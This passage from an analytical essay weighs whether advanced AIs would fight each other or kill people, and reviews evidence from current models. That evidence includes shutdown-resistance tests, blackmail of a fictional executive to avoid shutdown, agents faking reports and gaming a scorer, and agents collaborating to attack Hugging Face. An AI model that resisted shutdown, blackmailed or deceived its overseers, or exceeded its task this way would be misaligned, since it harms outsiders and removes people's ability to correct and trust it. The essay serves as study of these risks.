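Clifton proposes that an AI disclose its secret only under certain conditions. The two AIs could let copies of themselves examine each other in private and send back only what they needed for a bargain, such as the odds of victory. Or one AI could reveal its technology after the other had bound itself not to exploit what it learned. Clifton cites work with DiGiovanni claiming that AIs able to disclose conditionally and bind themselves always have an efficient outcome available. But nobody has built a system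 that can examine a rival, report one number and verifiably forget the rest.

### Simulated wars and mergers

A simulated war would let two AIs find out who would win without destroying anything. If the winner took everything, the simulation would work much like Powell's lottery, and the loser might likewise fight rather than hand everything over.

A safer approach would be to run the simulation thousands of times and divide the resource in proportion to each side's wins. Two equally matched AIs would then get half each, which is more than either could expect from a real war, so neither would gain by breaking the deal.

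Armies already use war games, but they do not let the results settle real disputes. An accurate simulation would also need information about both sides' secret weapons and plans, so the two sides would first have to solve the disclosure problem. Clifton adds that simulations requiring a great deal of computing power might be the only way to find out how willing a complex AI civilization is to fight, and that this limit could be permanent.

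Merging would remove the AIs' need to keep trusting each other. Clifton calls one version a "value handshake," in which two AIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If one wanted theorems and the other wanted paperclips, the successor could use half of their computers and factories for each. The treaty would have to specify this division, because a successor that maximized the total number of theorems and paperclips might make only paperclips if they were easier to produce.

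Merging remains a conjecture because nobody knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the goal its designers intend. Two superintelligences might be better at setting an AI's goal than people are, and each could watch the other's work. But they would still have to hand over their resources and shut down their old selves, and either might keep a hidden copy on a distant server to retake control once its rival was gone.

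### Why clever AIs might still fight

Clifton gives two reasons why these devices might arrive too late. First, early AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they could design a trustworthy successor or understand a rival's code. Second, even an AI that could do these things might not have time. If it spent a year making itself easier to inspect while its rival spent the year becoming more powerful, it could lose a war between them.

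Reliable promises can also cause wars. Suppose two equally matched AIs must divide a resource, and each can make a binding promise in advance to fight rather than accept less than 55%. War would destroy 20% of the resource and leave each with 40% on average. If each AI thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will give way and a 20% chance that its rival has made the same promise, it expects 52% from making the promise and 48% from insisting on half. Both therefore make the promise and then have to fight.

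Better inspection would not prevent this if each AI had to make its vow before it saw the other's. Clifton proposes adding a fallback, under which the AIs would bargain again if their vows turned out to be incompatible. The second round could need a fallback of its own. To make threats less harmful, he also proposes building an AI that takes threats against something trivial, such as the simulation of clouds, as seriously as threats against what its overseer values. A rival that threatened the trivial thing and carried out its threat would do little damage.

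An AI might also care less than expected about the losses from war. If developers trained AIs to beat one another's scores, an AI that gave up one point to make its rival lose three would gain two points relative to that rival. Repeated training of this kind could make an AI spiteful, and so more willing to fight because it values harm to the other side. A taste for risk would have a similar effect. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an AI would be so spiteful that it saw war as no loss at all, but milder spite would still reduce the number of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

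Even if the devices worked, people might not benefit. They have no source code to show, and they would need another AI's help to read an AI's code well enough to check its promises. AIs might therefore be able to make firm agreements with one another that they could not make with people. Karnofsky argued that rival AIs might side together against their owners. His argument assumed that they would cooperate, and reliable agreements would make that easier. If the AIs merged, people who had counted on them to keep one another in check would face a single, stronger opponent.

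## If the AI is far stronger: killing without combat

Combat takes two sides that can hurt each other, so it becomes less likely as one side becomes much stronger. If an AI grew so strong that people could no longer damage anything it needed, it could attack them and lose almost nothing. People would have no way to fight back, so there would be no war. But they would be safe only if the AI had no reason to attack, and strength alone would not remove its reasons.

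The bargaining formulas still apply to an AI this strong, but the numbers become tiny. Suppose the AI and humanity dispute the Sun's output. The AI puts its chance of losing a war at one in a billion and expects the war to destroy a billionth of the resource. It will accept any deal that leaves people no more than about two billionths. The Earth catches about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light, according to Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, so the AI would rather leave people their daylight than fight them for it. If both figures fell to one in ten billion, the AI would leave people at most 0.2 billionths and would prefer to attack. (These numbers are invented, except for the Earth's share of sunlight.) An AI this strong would be comparing two losses that are both close to zero, one from killing people and the other from sparing them.

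In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second, with no warning and nobody left to retaliate. AI Impacts objected that an AI that still needed human workers would doom itself by doing this, but Yudkowsky means an AI that no longer depends on human infrastructure. This scenario describes how a conflict would end but doesn't explain why an AI would start one.

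The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) would have trouble recording killing without combat as a war, so even human extinction could be missing from a list of armed conflicts. UCDP's category of one-sided violence fits better, but it would not apply if the AI's factories overheated the planet and killed people unintentionally.

### Killing as an aim and as a side effect

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, also distinguish deliberate from unintended killing. They define an omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort omnicides into five categories. The first is unintentional omnicide. The other four are intentional and differ by who intended the killing: a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or the AI itself. They put an event that fits several categories into the first one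 that fits, in the order given here.

Critch and Tsimerman borrow a rule about intent from criminal law. If someone means to commit one murder and many others die as a result, the law can treat all the deaths as murder. So if an AI killed a thousand soldiers to seize a power grid, and nearly everyone else then died because the food supply collapsed, they would call the omnicide intentional, even though the AI meant to kill only the soldiers.

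Intent in this sense does not require malice, so an AI that kills people to stop them from building a rival belongs in the same category as one that hates them. Three of the five categories also attribute the intent to humans, who might use a powerful AI to kill for them.

The distinction affects what could protect people. As with the survival and resource motives, becoming harmless would help only against an AI that saw them as a threat. If the AI were only using up what they live on, they would need it to place some value on their survival or have some other reason to spare them.

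### What killing people would gain

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in reply to Grace's post about trading with ants. He assumes the AI is truly indifferent to people and asks why it would not leave them alone.

His first reason, which he had already given with Benson-Tilsen, is that an AI could take energy and materials from living things as well as from the asteroids. A little extra energy early on would speed up its expansion into space, letting it reach some galaxies before they moved out of range forever. The AI could also kill people without touching them if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, because the Earth would freeze.

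His second reason is that people could threaten the AI indirectly:

1. People who have built one superintelligence could build another.
2. The first superintelligence might have nothing to fear from people themselves, but it could have a lot to fear from a second one.
3. Killing people would be easier than building everything to withstand a rival. It would also be easier than watching people closely enough to stop them, since they would try to evade the watch.
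4. The AI therefore has a reason to kill them.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. A commenter under the post argues that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little power compared with that person's body. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body uses 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for all of humanity, which is about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. Even if the guards used ten times that much, the total would be far below a trillionth. This answers Soares if the AI already controls the Sun's energy. A newly built AI with a few thousand computers would not have the resources to guard eight billion people, and it would also be the most vulnerable to a rival. The second reason is therefore strongest while the AI is still fairly weak.

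Soares also considers why people have not killed all the cows. He replies that we don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful to us than a cow. When cars became more useful than horses, the number of horses fell sharply, and the remaining horses are there because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around might keep them for the same reason. But Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

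Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain from killing people. He guesses that it would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thinks an AI would gain even less from burning living things for fuel than from the time it could save by building as fast as possible without regard for the Earth's climate. He also thinks a moderately advanced civilization could spend less than a trillionth of its resources on security against people and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them.

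When the gain is this small, even a very weak preference for sparing people could outweigh it. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist, or treating fictional characters well. An AI might care about its creators to a similar degree. He adds that a weak preference could also lead an AI to kill people it had almost no material reason to harm. Overall, he thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance closer to 50% than to 99%.

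Soares answered that he had not thought much about this and had wanted only to explain what an indifferent AI would do. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to create an optimized imitation of humanity, and he would still count that as killing us. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

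Soares and Christiano disagree less about resources than about the AI's psychology. Soares does not dispute how much an AI would gain by killing everyone, and Christiano accepts that a fully indifferent AI could do so for a trivial gain. But Christiano doubts that anyone can be confident an AI would be fully indifferent, because minds tend to have messy preferences and people would have been a large part of the AI's early experience.

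### What sparing people would cost

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks this delay would be the AI's main loss from sparing them, amounting to well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If an AI expected to use resources at a steady rate for ten billion years, a month's delay would reduce its total use by one part in 120 billion.

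This depends on the AI being extremely patient. The "patient" AI in Saklakov's model has a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If each step is a year, a month's delay would lose that AI about 0.08% of everything it values, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. By this standard, an AI would lose little by sparing people only if it cared almost as much about the distant future as about next month. Greenblatt recognizes the problem, but says that an impatient AI would also be less likely to attempt a takeover and more willing to accept a deal.

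An AI could also spare people without sparing much else. Greenblatt distinguishes three levels of mercy:

- It could preserve the Earth, which he thinks would probably still use up less than a billionth of its resources.
- It could boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, which would use up less.
- It could scan people's brains and run them as software, which might use up only a trillionth. He counts this as death unless the people concerned would accept it on reflection.

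Yudkowsky disagrees with people who say that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He objects that they treat a small sacrifice as if it were none. He compares asking a superintelligence to let sunlight through to the Earth with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but most people who asked him would not get the money. Yudkowsky says that whether Arnault would pay depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, because being very rich does very little to make someone spend $77 on a goal that is not theirs.

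He also doubts that an AI with modest ambitions would solve the problem. If a company built a superintelligence that ran on one solar panel in the woods and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Its competitors would do the same. People need to worry about the AI that always has a use for more energy.

Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim he was attacking but not Christiano's, because Arnault may refuse a stranger and still spend much more than $77 on things he barely cares about. Yudkowsky anticipates part of this reply by pointing out that if Arnault gave $77 to random causes, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them, and there are many more possible causes than that. But people would not be a random cause to an AI that they had built and that had learned from them. The disagreement again depends on whether this history would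 leave the AI with any preference about people.

A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an AI could value humans slightly without spending even a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI might prefer a world with people in it to one without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to either. If preserving the Earth meant losing that galaxy, the AI would take the galaxy, even if it were only a billionth of the total.

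Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources when the decision comes, so the AI in this example would not qualify. He agrees that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep people. But he thinks many minds would be different, such as people with fairly utilitarian views, who probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His definition answers the commenter's objection about what the term means, but it also makes slight caring a stronger condition than it sounds. Another commenter found it implausible that a superintelligence would care in this way.

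### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's best guess is that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. These are personal judgments on a very speculative topic, and he calls them "pretty low-effort notes". By extinction he means that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. He excludes takeovers in which AIs gain power by making deals with people and mostly keep those deals.

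He builds the estimates from three causes. The figures in the table are all his own guesses.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it causes extinction | Average share of people it kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself | Not given | 5%* | 25%* |
| A wish to kill people | 8% | 4% | Not given |

*If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

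Industrial expansion is the largest source of extinction in his estimate, and he gives the most detail on it.

1. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs in control would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive.
2. He puts the chance that a small motivation would not be enough at about 20%.
3. The chance that the motivation exists and suffices is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or around 70%.
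4. He allows for a 30% chance of a much stronger motivation, and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly. These raise people's chances a little.
5. He ends with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills all of them.

A small motivation might not be enough if the AI were very impatient or racing against other AIs. The AI might also never act on it. Human organizations are bad at fulfilling tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, although Greenblatt thinks this is less likely to be a problem for an AI that is already rebuilding a planet.

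He sees two possible reasons for an AI to spare people. It might care about them to some degree, or somebody else might give it a reason to keep them alive. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans. Greenblatt includes more exotic bargains, in which an AI acts on what it predicts distant parties would offer even though it can never contact them. Soares thinks some of these outcomes are plausible but says the idea behind one form of these bargains has always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him.

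The result is very sensitive to the first step. One commenter under the Redwood Research post would not put the chance of even slight caring above 10% or 15%, and based most of that on trade with aliens. Using 12.5% instead of 85% lowers the chance that a small motivation exists and suffices from 68% to 10%. Neither side has an experiment or historical record that could decide between their numbers. One person's estimate can also change a lot. A commenter under Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then said it felt more like a third, and later lowered it to 20%.

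The second cause of death is that killing people helps the AI gain or keep power. Greenblatt thinks this could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. He expects more deaths if the AI is weaker, because it would be harder for it to be sure of winning without killing people. After an incomplete takeover, it might kill most people because they were still a slight threat. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could add to the death toll. But an AI that needed human allies for a time might do better by killing fewer people.

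A very strong AI would hardly need to kill anyone to win, so greater strength would reduce deaths from combat. But it would also make industrial expansion more likely to go ahead unopposed. Whether the AI killed people after winning would depend on how much it valued their survival.

Greenblatt considers the third cause, an AI wanting to kill people or do something equivalent, unlikely but possible. People feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could end up with harmful preferences about them. For example, it might want to rewire everyone's brain to approve of it, which he counts as death. He thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably come to care about something less specific than the condition of the humans alive at the time.

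He combines the three into an overall extinction chance of about 25%. (His figures give about 23% if the 5% applies only where industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.) In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half. Out of eight billion people, that is an average of four billion deaths, taken across futures in which everyone dies and others in which very few do.

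Greenblatt thinks the difference between an expected share of deaths of 25% and one of 90% should probably not change what anyone does about the risk, since people would have lost control of their future either way. Christiano says much the same about his own estimate. But the difference matters for judging whether a takeover would be violent, since an AI could take all power from people and leave them alive.

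### Would people fight back?

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt, expects very few futures to fall between almost no deaths and extinction. His main objection is that people would resist desperately if they saw that industry was going to boil the oceans and kill them. They would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions afterwards.

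He adds that societies often limit the damage from a threat until their defenses fail, and then suffer much greater losses. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds and medicine. An army may protect civilians from an enemy that wants to kill them all, but the killing can spread quickly once the army loses. He also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill roughly 35% or 50% of the passengers.

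Levin's personal estimates are:

- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant that the AI keeps in something like a zoo;
- an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people;
- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

He says this implies that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. The 89% seems to assume that none of the 63% involves a takeover. If the cases in the 8% kill half of humanity on average, expected deaths make up 33 of the remaining 37 percentage points, or 89%. If 20 of the 63 points were instead takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the figure would fall to about 58%, close to Greenblatt's. Much of the gap may therefore depend on how often an AI could take over while killing almost no one, and the argument about resistance to industry does little to settle that.

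Levin is probably right that people would resist if they saw the danger and still could. But a strong enough AI could disarm or confine them, which might be almost as easy as killing them. It would exterminate them for resisting only if it didn't care enough about them to take the extra trouble. His objection is stronger for an AI that people could still hurt, because waiting while they tried would be too risky. Resistance to such an AI might also lead to something like combat, at least until people's defenses failed.

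The comparison with airliners is weaker, and Levin himself calls it loose. A crash is over in seconds, but an AI that had taken control could stop killing once it had what it wanted. If it needed the land under a few cities, or wanted to break one country's resistance, it might kill millions and leave billions alive.

Levin also questions whether a misaligned AI would be rational enough for calculations about galaxies to describe its behavior. An AI could have some sort of breakdown and kill everyone, even if sparing them would take few of its resources and killing them would put it at great risk.

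### Races between AIs

Everything so far assumes that one AI, or a group acting together, controls what happens to the Earth. Christiano thinks that if people die after a takeover, the most likely cause is conflict between powerful AIs. An AI at war might have to build as fast as it could, or seize nearby resources, to avoid losing to its rival. He considers this more likely than Soares's scenario, in which an AI that does not care about people at all kills them for resources.

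An AI can lose far more by sparing people if it is racing a rival. Suppose two AIs have equal industrial capacity, and each doubles its capacity every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people and the other doesn't, it ends up with half its rival's capacity, and so a third of the total instead of half. It has lost a sixth of everything by pausing. An AI with no rival would lose one part in 120 billion from the same delay, so the racing AI's loss is 20 billion times as large, even before counting the danger that the stronger AI will now defeat it.

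If both AIs paused, they would stay equal and each would lose almost nothing. But even if both cared slightly about people, they might not pause if neither could trust the other to do the same. Reliable agreements between AIs might therefore save people's lives, though they could also leave people facing a single stronger opponent. At least one AI would still have to raise the subject. Another commenter under Soares's post observes that AIs could agree on how to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

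Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race would endanger people only briefly, and their fate would depend on the winner's preferences. The race would be much more dangerous if several AIs stayed close in power for years. Greenblatt adds that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths.

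A war between AIs would be combat, since both sides could hurt each other. Some people might fight as allies of one AI or another, but most would be bystanders. A commenter in the same discussion notes that colonial powers fought one another constantly while they conquered other peoples, and their rivalry did not save those peoples. An AI that had no quarrel with humanity and nothing to fear from it could still destroy the farmland, water and air that people need in its hurry to defeat another AI.

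## What present AI systems do

The arguments so far concern AIs that nobody has built. Most of today's leading AI systems are language models, which developers train first on huge amounts of text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. An agent combines a language model with a program that lets it run commands and see the results. In tests, language models have sabotaged shutdown scripts, blackmailed fictional executives and launched nuclear weapons in simulated crises. In July 2026, hundreds of agents attacked a real company. None of these cases was a war between AI and people, and some provide very little evidence about why an AI might start one.

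### Shutdown tests

The most thorough shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, which published its results in 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the design:

1. The model solves a list of math problems, running a command each time it wants the next one.
2. Partway through, a message warns that the next use of this command will run a script that shuts the model down.
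3. The model counts as resisting if it still manages to answer later problems.

The experiment covered thirteen models and, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), more than 100,000 trials. When the instructions didn't mention shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

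Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what people wanted. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning. Under their stricter standard, the model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem. It complied in 7% of runs without advance notice and in 84% when its instructions said to allow shutdown. When the instructions also explained how to comply and said that shutdown took priority over the math, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even when the researchers told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. In many of the earlier runs where it did not comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle.

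The researchers also asked for the shutdown after the model had finished its math. Gemini, o3 and another OpenAI model complied every time. A system that aimed to stay on as an end in itself would still have had a reason to resist, so this is good evidence that the original behavior came mostly from the goal of finishing the task.

The effect of clearer instructions is weaker evidence against the theory that most goals give an agent a reason to survive. The models in the original test had much the same reason to resist shutdown as Russell's coffee robot, which has no wish to live either. The clearer instructions worked because the models gave more weight to what people told them than to the math problems, and a superintelligence might not. Developers also cannot list in advance every harmful action that might help with a task.

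Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He denies that Palisade's results are much evidence about situations where resisting would lead to catastrophe. The models were doing harmless math, the results came from one study of one task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in DeepMind's tests.

A model might refuse shutdown over a math quiz but accept it if continuing would kill people. Grok 4 stood out for resisting shutdown only in runs where the researchers had told the models to allow it. Without that instruction, all three of the most capable models, which are the closest to a superintelligence, usually resisted.

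Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs also leaves room for rare failures. If a model resisted 0.3% of the time, researchers would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs. A networked AI with a million copies and the same failure rate would have 3,000 copies that resisted. (This matters less if the copies cannot reach their own off-switch. As *The Law of Stop* points out, a model's output does nothing until a program executes it.)

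### Blackmail in a fictional company

In one of Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, Claude 4 could read the emails of a fictional company. It could work out from them that a supervisor there planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic tested 16 models in scenarios like this. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. In a deliberately extreme version, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life. Of these tests, this one comes closest to killing without combat, because the executive could not have fought back.

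The high figures depend on how the researchers built the scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) objects that harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given. Some models reasoned about their value to the company instead of their own survival. The review rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. It adds that the experiments covered only sudden crises and did not test for quieter strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources in advance.

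The missing options matter for the question of war. The theorem-proving AI described earlier preferred spare computer time at night to most forms of resistance, but nobody offered Anthropic's models anything similar. A better test of whether models would choose a deal over a threat would include an executive who was willing to negotiate.

In another version, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would share their goals. Most still resorted to blackmail. An agent that cared only about its goal should have welcomed a better successor that shared it. Some models doubted that the replacement really had the same goals, which would be a sensible reason to object. Others declared that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mix of causes, including bad reasoning and distrust of the setup.

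In 2026, Yida Lu and colleagues reported similar behavior. They wrote 1,000 scenarios that put models under pressure to survive, and found that models chose unethical ways to protect themselves. In a related case study, financial AI agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and then denied it. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing a human instinct to protect others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents.

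Studies of shutdown resistance measure different things. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a model can count as resisting if it pleads for its life, asks for a backup copy, or says, in answer to a hypothetical question, that it would resist, but not if it offers to finish outstanding work. This is a reasonable way to look for changes in a model's attitude, but a model that says it would resist may never do so, and one that intends to resist has a good reason not to say so.

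### Models as heads of state

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two 2024 studies of language models in war games. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne studied how models behave in a longer crisis, when they can build reputations and learn about each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced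 a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. They rarely launched strategic nuclear attacks, but some did. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly, and the most conciliatory move any of them made was to reduce the level of violence.

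This is weaker evidence against the argument that rational opponents usually settle than it seems, because every game ended with a winner, by knockout in 86% of cases and otherwise on the balance of status between the two sides. A player who wants to win gets nothing from coming second, whereas a leader who wants half of a disputed territory can get it through a compromise.

A more basic problem is that the simulation assigned the models their roles. A model that orders a missile strike while playing the president of an invented country has not revealed any goal of its own. The games show that a model can plan and deceive when its role calls for it, which matters to the defense ministries that Payne says are exploring AI to help with crisis decisions. But the games cannot show that a model would fight people if nobody had assigned it an enemy.

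The three models played the same kinds of role quite differently, so the role does not explain everything. Deadlines also had a large effect. Payne's results imply that Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with a time limit, and that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a time limit. GPT-5.2 seemed passive until it faced defeat at a deadline, and then it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons.

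These numbers are small, and different scenarios might have produced a different pattern. Still, they are a reason for caution in interpreting a model's good behavior in tests without a deadline. An AI that expects its developers to replace it also faces a deadline, and such tests could miss what it would do as the date approached.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of why they did it. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

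OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skill with ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a secret code from a piece of software by exploiting one particular weakness. The test's creators estimated that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs, because the weakness did not give access to the code. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. They did not simply submit the codes, because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating.

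The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the attempt to fool this scorer. Agents were looking for information about how the scorer worked, and about 700 of them took part. The Decoder had earlier reported OpenAI's account that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. But METR found that stealing answers seemed to matter less than understanding the scorer, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

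The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they got the codes, and they spent several days attacking a company to defeat that check. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores by handing in what they had on the first night.

No human organized this. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of the recipients passed parts of the work on. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with the first agent. The agents developed rules for sharing tools and vetoing one another's plans, but they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

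Some agents deliberately broke or ended their own runs to learn how the scorer behaved, which helped the group but made them almost certain to fail their own tasks. Some also looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. This is almost the opposite of what a survival instinct would produce. It fits Bostrom's point that software running in many copies need not value any one copy much.

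More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. They recognized that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help with the cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers." One OpenAI researcher noted that the developers had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of this. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

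The agents showed little sign of hostility toward people. In the short summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their efforts to falsify records were aimed at the scorer. When Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, some of the agents still running decided to wait, and one told the others that its line of work could not continue.

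The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze it. They could not question the other model, an internal one responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The agreement also excluded the question that matters most here, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

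Even so, the incident is better evidence than any of the laboratory tests, because the company was real and nobody had scripted a choice between surrender and crime for the agents. It supports Karnofsky's assumption that many copies of an AI could work together against people's wishes. Cooperation was unusually easy for these agents, however, because they came from only two models and were all trying to pass the same test. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether AIs with different goals would trust one another.

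The incident also shows that an agent can harm outsiders even when it wants very little. These agents wanted a passing score, and they sought information, access and allies to get it. If they had weighed that score against the damage to a company that had done nothing to them, they should have stopped, but nothing they wanted depended on the company's welfare. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last. A commenter there offers a simpler reading, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator all helped. The two views are compatible, because the agents were dangerous as a result of trying that hard.

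### Models in Skynet's place

If language models learned from fiction how an AI is supposed to behave, they might act like Skynet in a similar situation. Sermanet and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for this with a science-fiction test. One question describes a defense network that is preparing a nuclear strike after concluding that its creators are the greatest threat to global stability. When given a list of rules to follow, the model rejected the launch and approved of the alternatives, such as asking human experts to check the conclusion.

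The model classified each possible action by whether it was desirable or whether it broke the rules, but did not have to choose an action itself. Three people supplied the correct answers, and the main results cover only the 189 answers on which all three agreed, which excluded the harder dilemmas. The model was also already familiar with the stories.

When the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, its agreement with the human answers fell from 79.4% to 23.3%. Some of the rule lists largely prevented this drop, and the best one kept agreement at 92.3%. A few lines of instructions can therefore change whether the same model recommends what Skynet should have done or endorses something closer to what Skynet did.

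Sermanet and colleagues argue more generally that a broadly capable AI will have the common sense to understand what people meant, and so is unlikely to turn the world into paperclips through a misunderstanding. That may be true, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood that people did not want them to. An AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. A test that asks a model to label answers mostly measures whether the model knows what people want.

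Fiction could still affect what a model does, because its training text includes many stories about machines. The clearest test would be to train two models on the same text, except with stories about hostile AI removed for one of them, and then give both the same shutdown tests. If the model trained with the stories resisted shutdown in 40% of runs and the other resisted in 10%, the stories would be responsible for most of the resistance. If both resisted in 40% of runs, the stories probably would not explain it. Removing the stories thoroughly would be difficult, since Skynet also appears in news articles, arguments about AI risk and discussions of earlier shutdown tests.

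A model that had never read about Skynet would still have read about people who did not want to die. The University of California researchers' suggestion about a human instinct to protect others does not depend on science fiction either. Self-preservation is also not an especially common motive in the fiction. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model tag the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works, and self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%, compared with 14.8% for misinterpreting instructions. However, famous films probably appear in training text far more often than obscure novels, so a model may have read much more about Skynet than these percentages suggest.

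### Instrumental reasoning, imitation and narrow tasks

A model that blackmails an executive or attacks a company might be reasoning toward a lasting goal, imitating a character, or trying too hard to finish a task. These causes can look identical in a single run, so researchers can tell them apart only by changing the situation and seeing whether the behavior changes.

| Explanation | A change that should stop the behavior | A change that should make little difference |
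|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning toward a lasting goal | Resistance no longer helps the goal | The scene becomes less like a film |
| Imitation of a role | The scene becomes less like a film | Resistance no longer helps any goal |
| Narrow pursuit of a task | The task ends, or people cancel it clearly | Shutdown becomes permanent |

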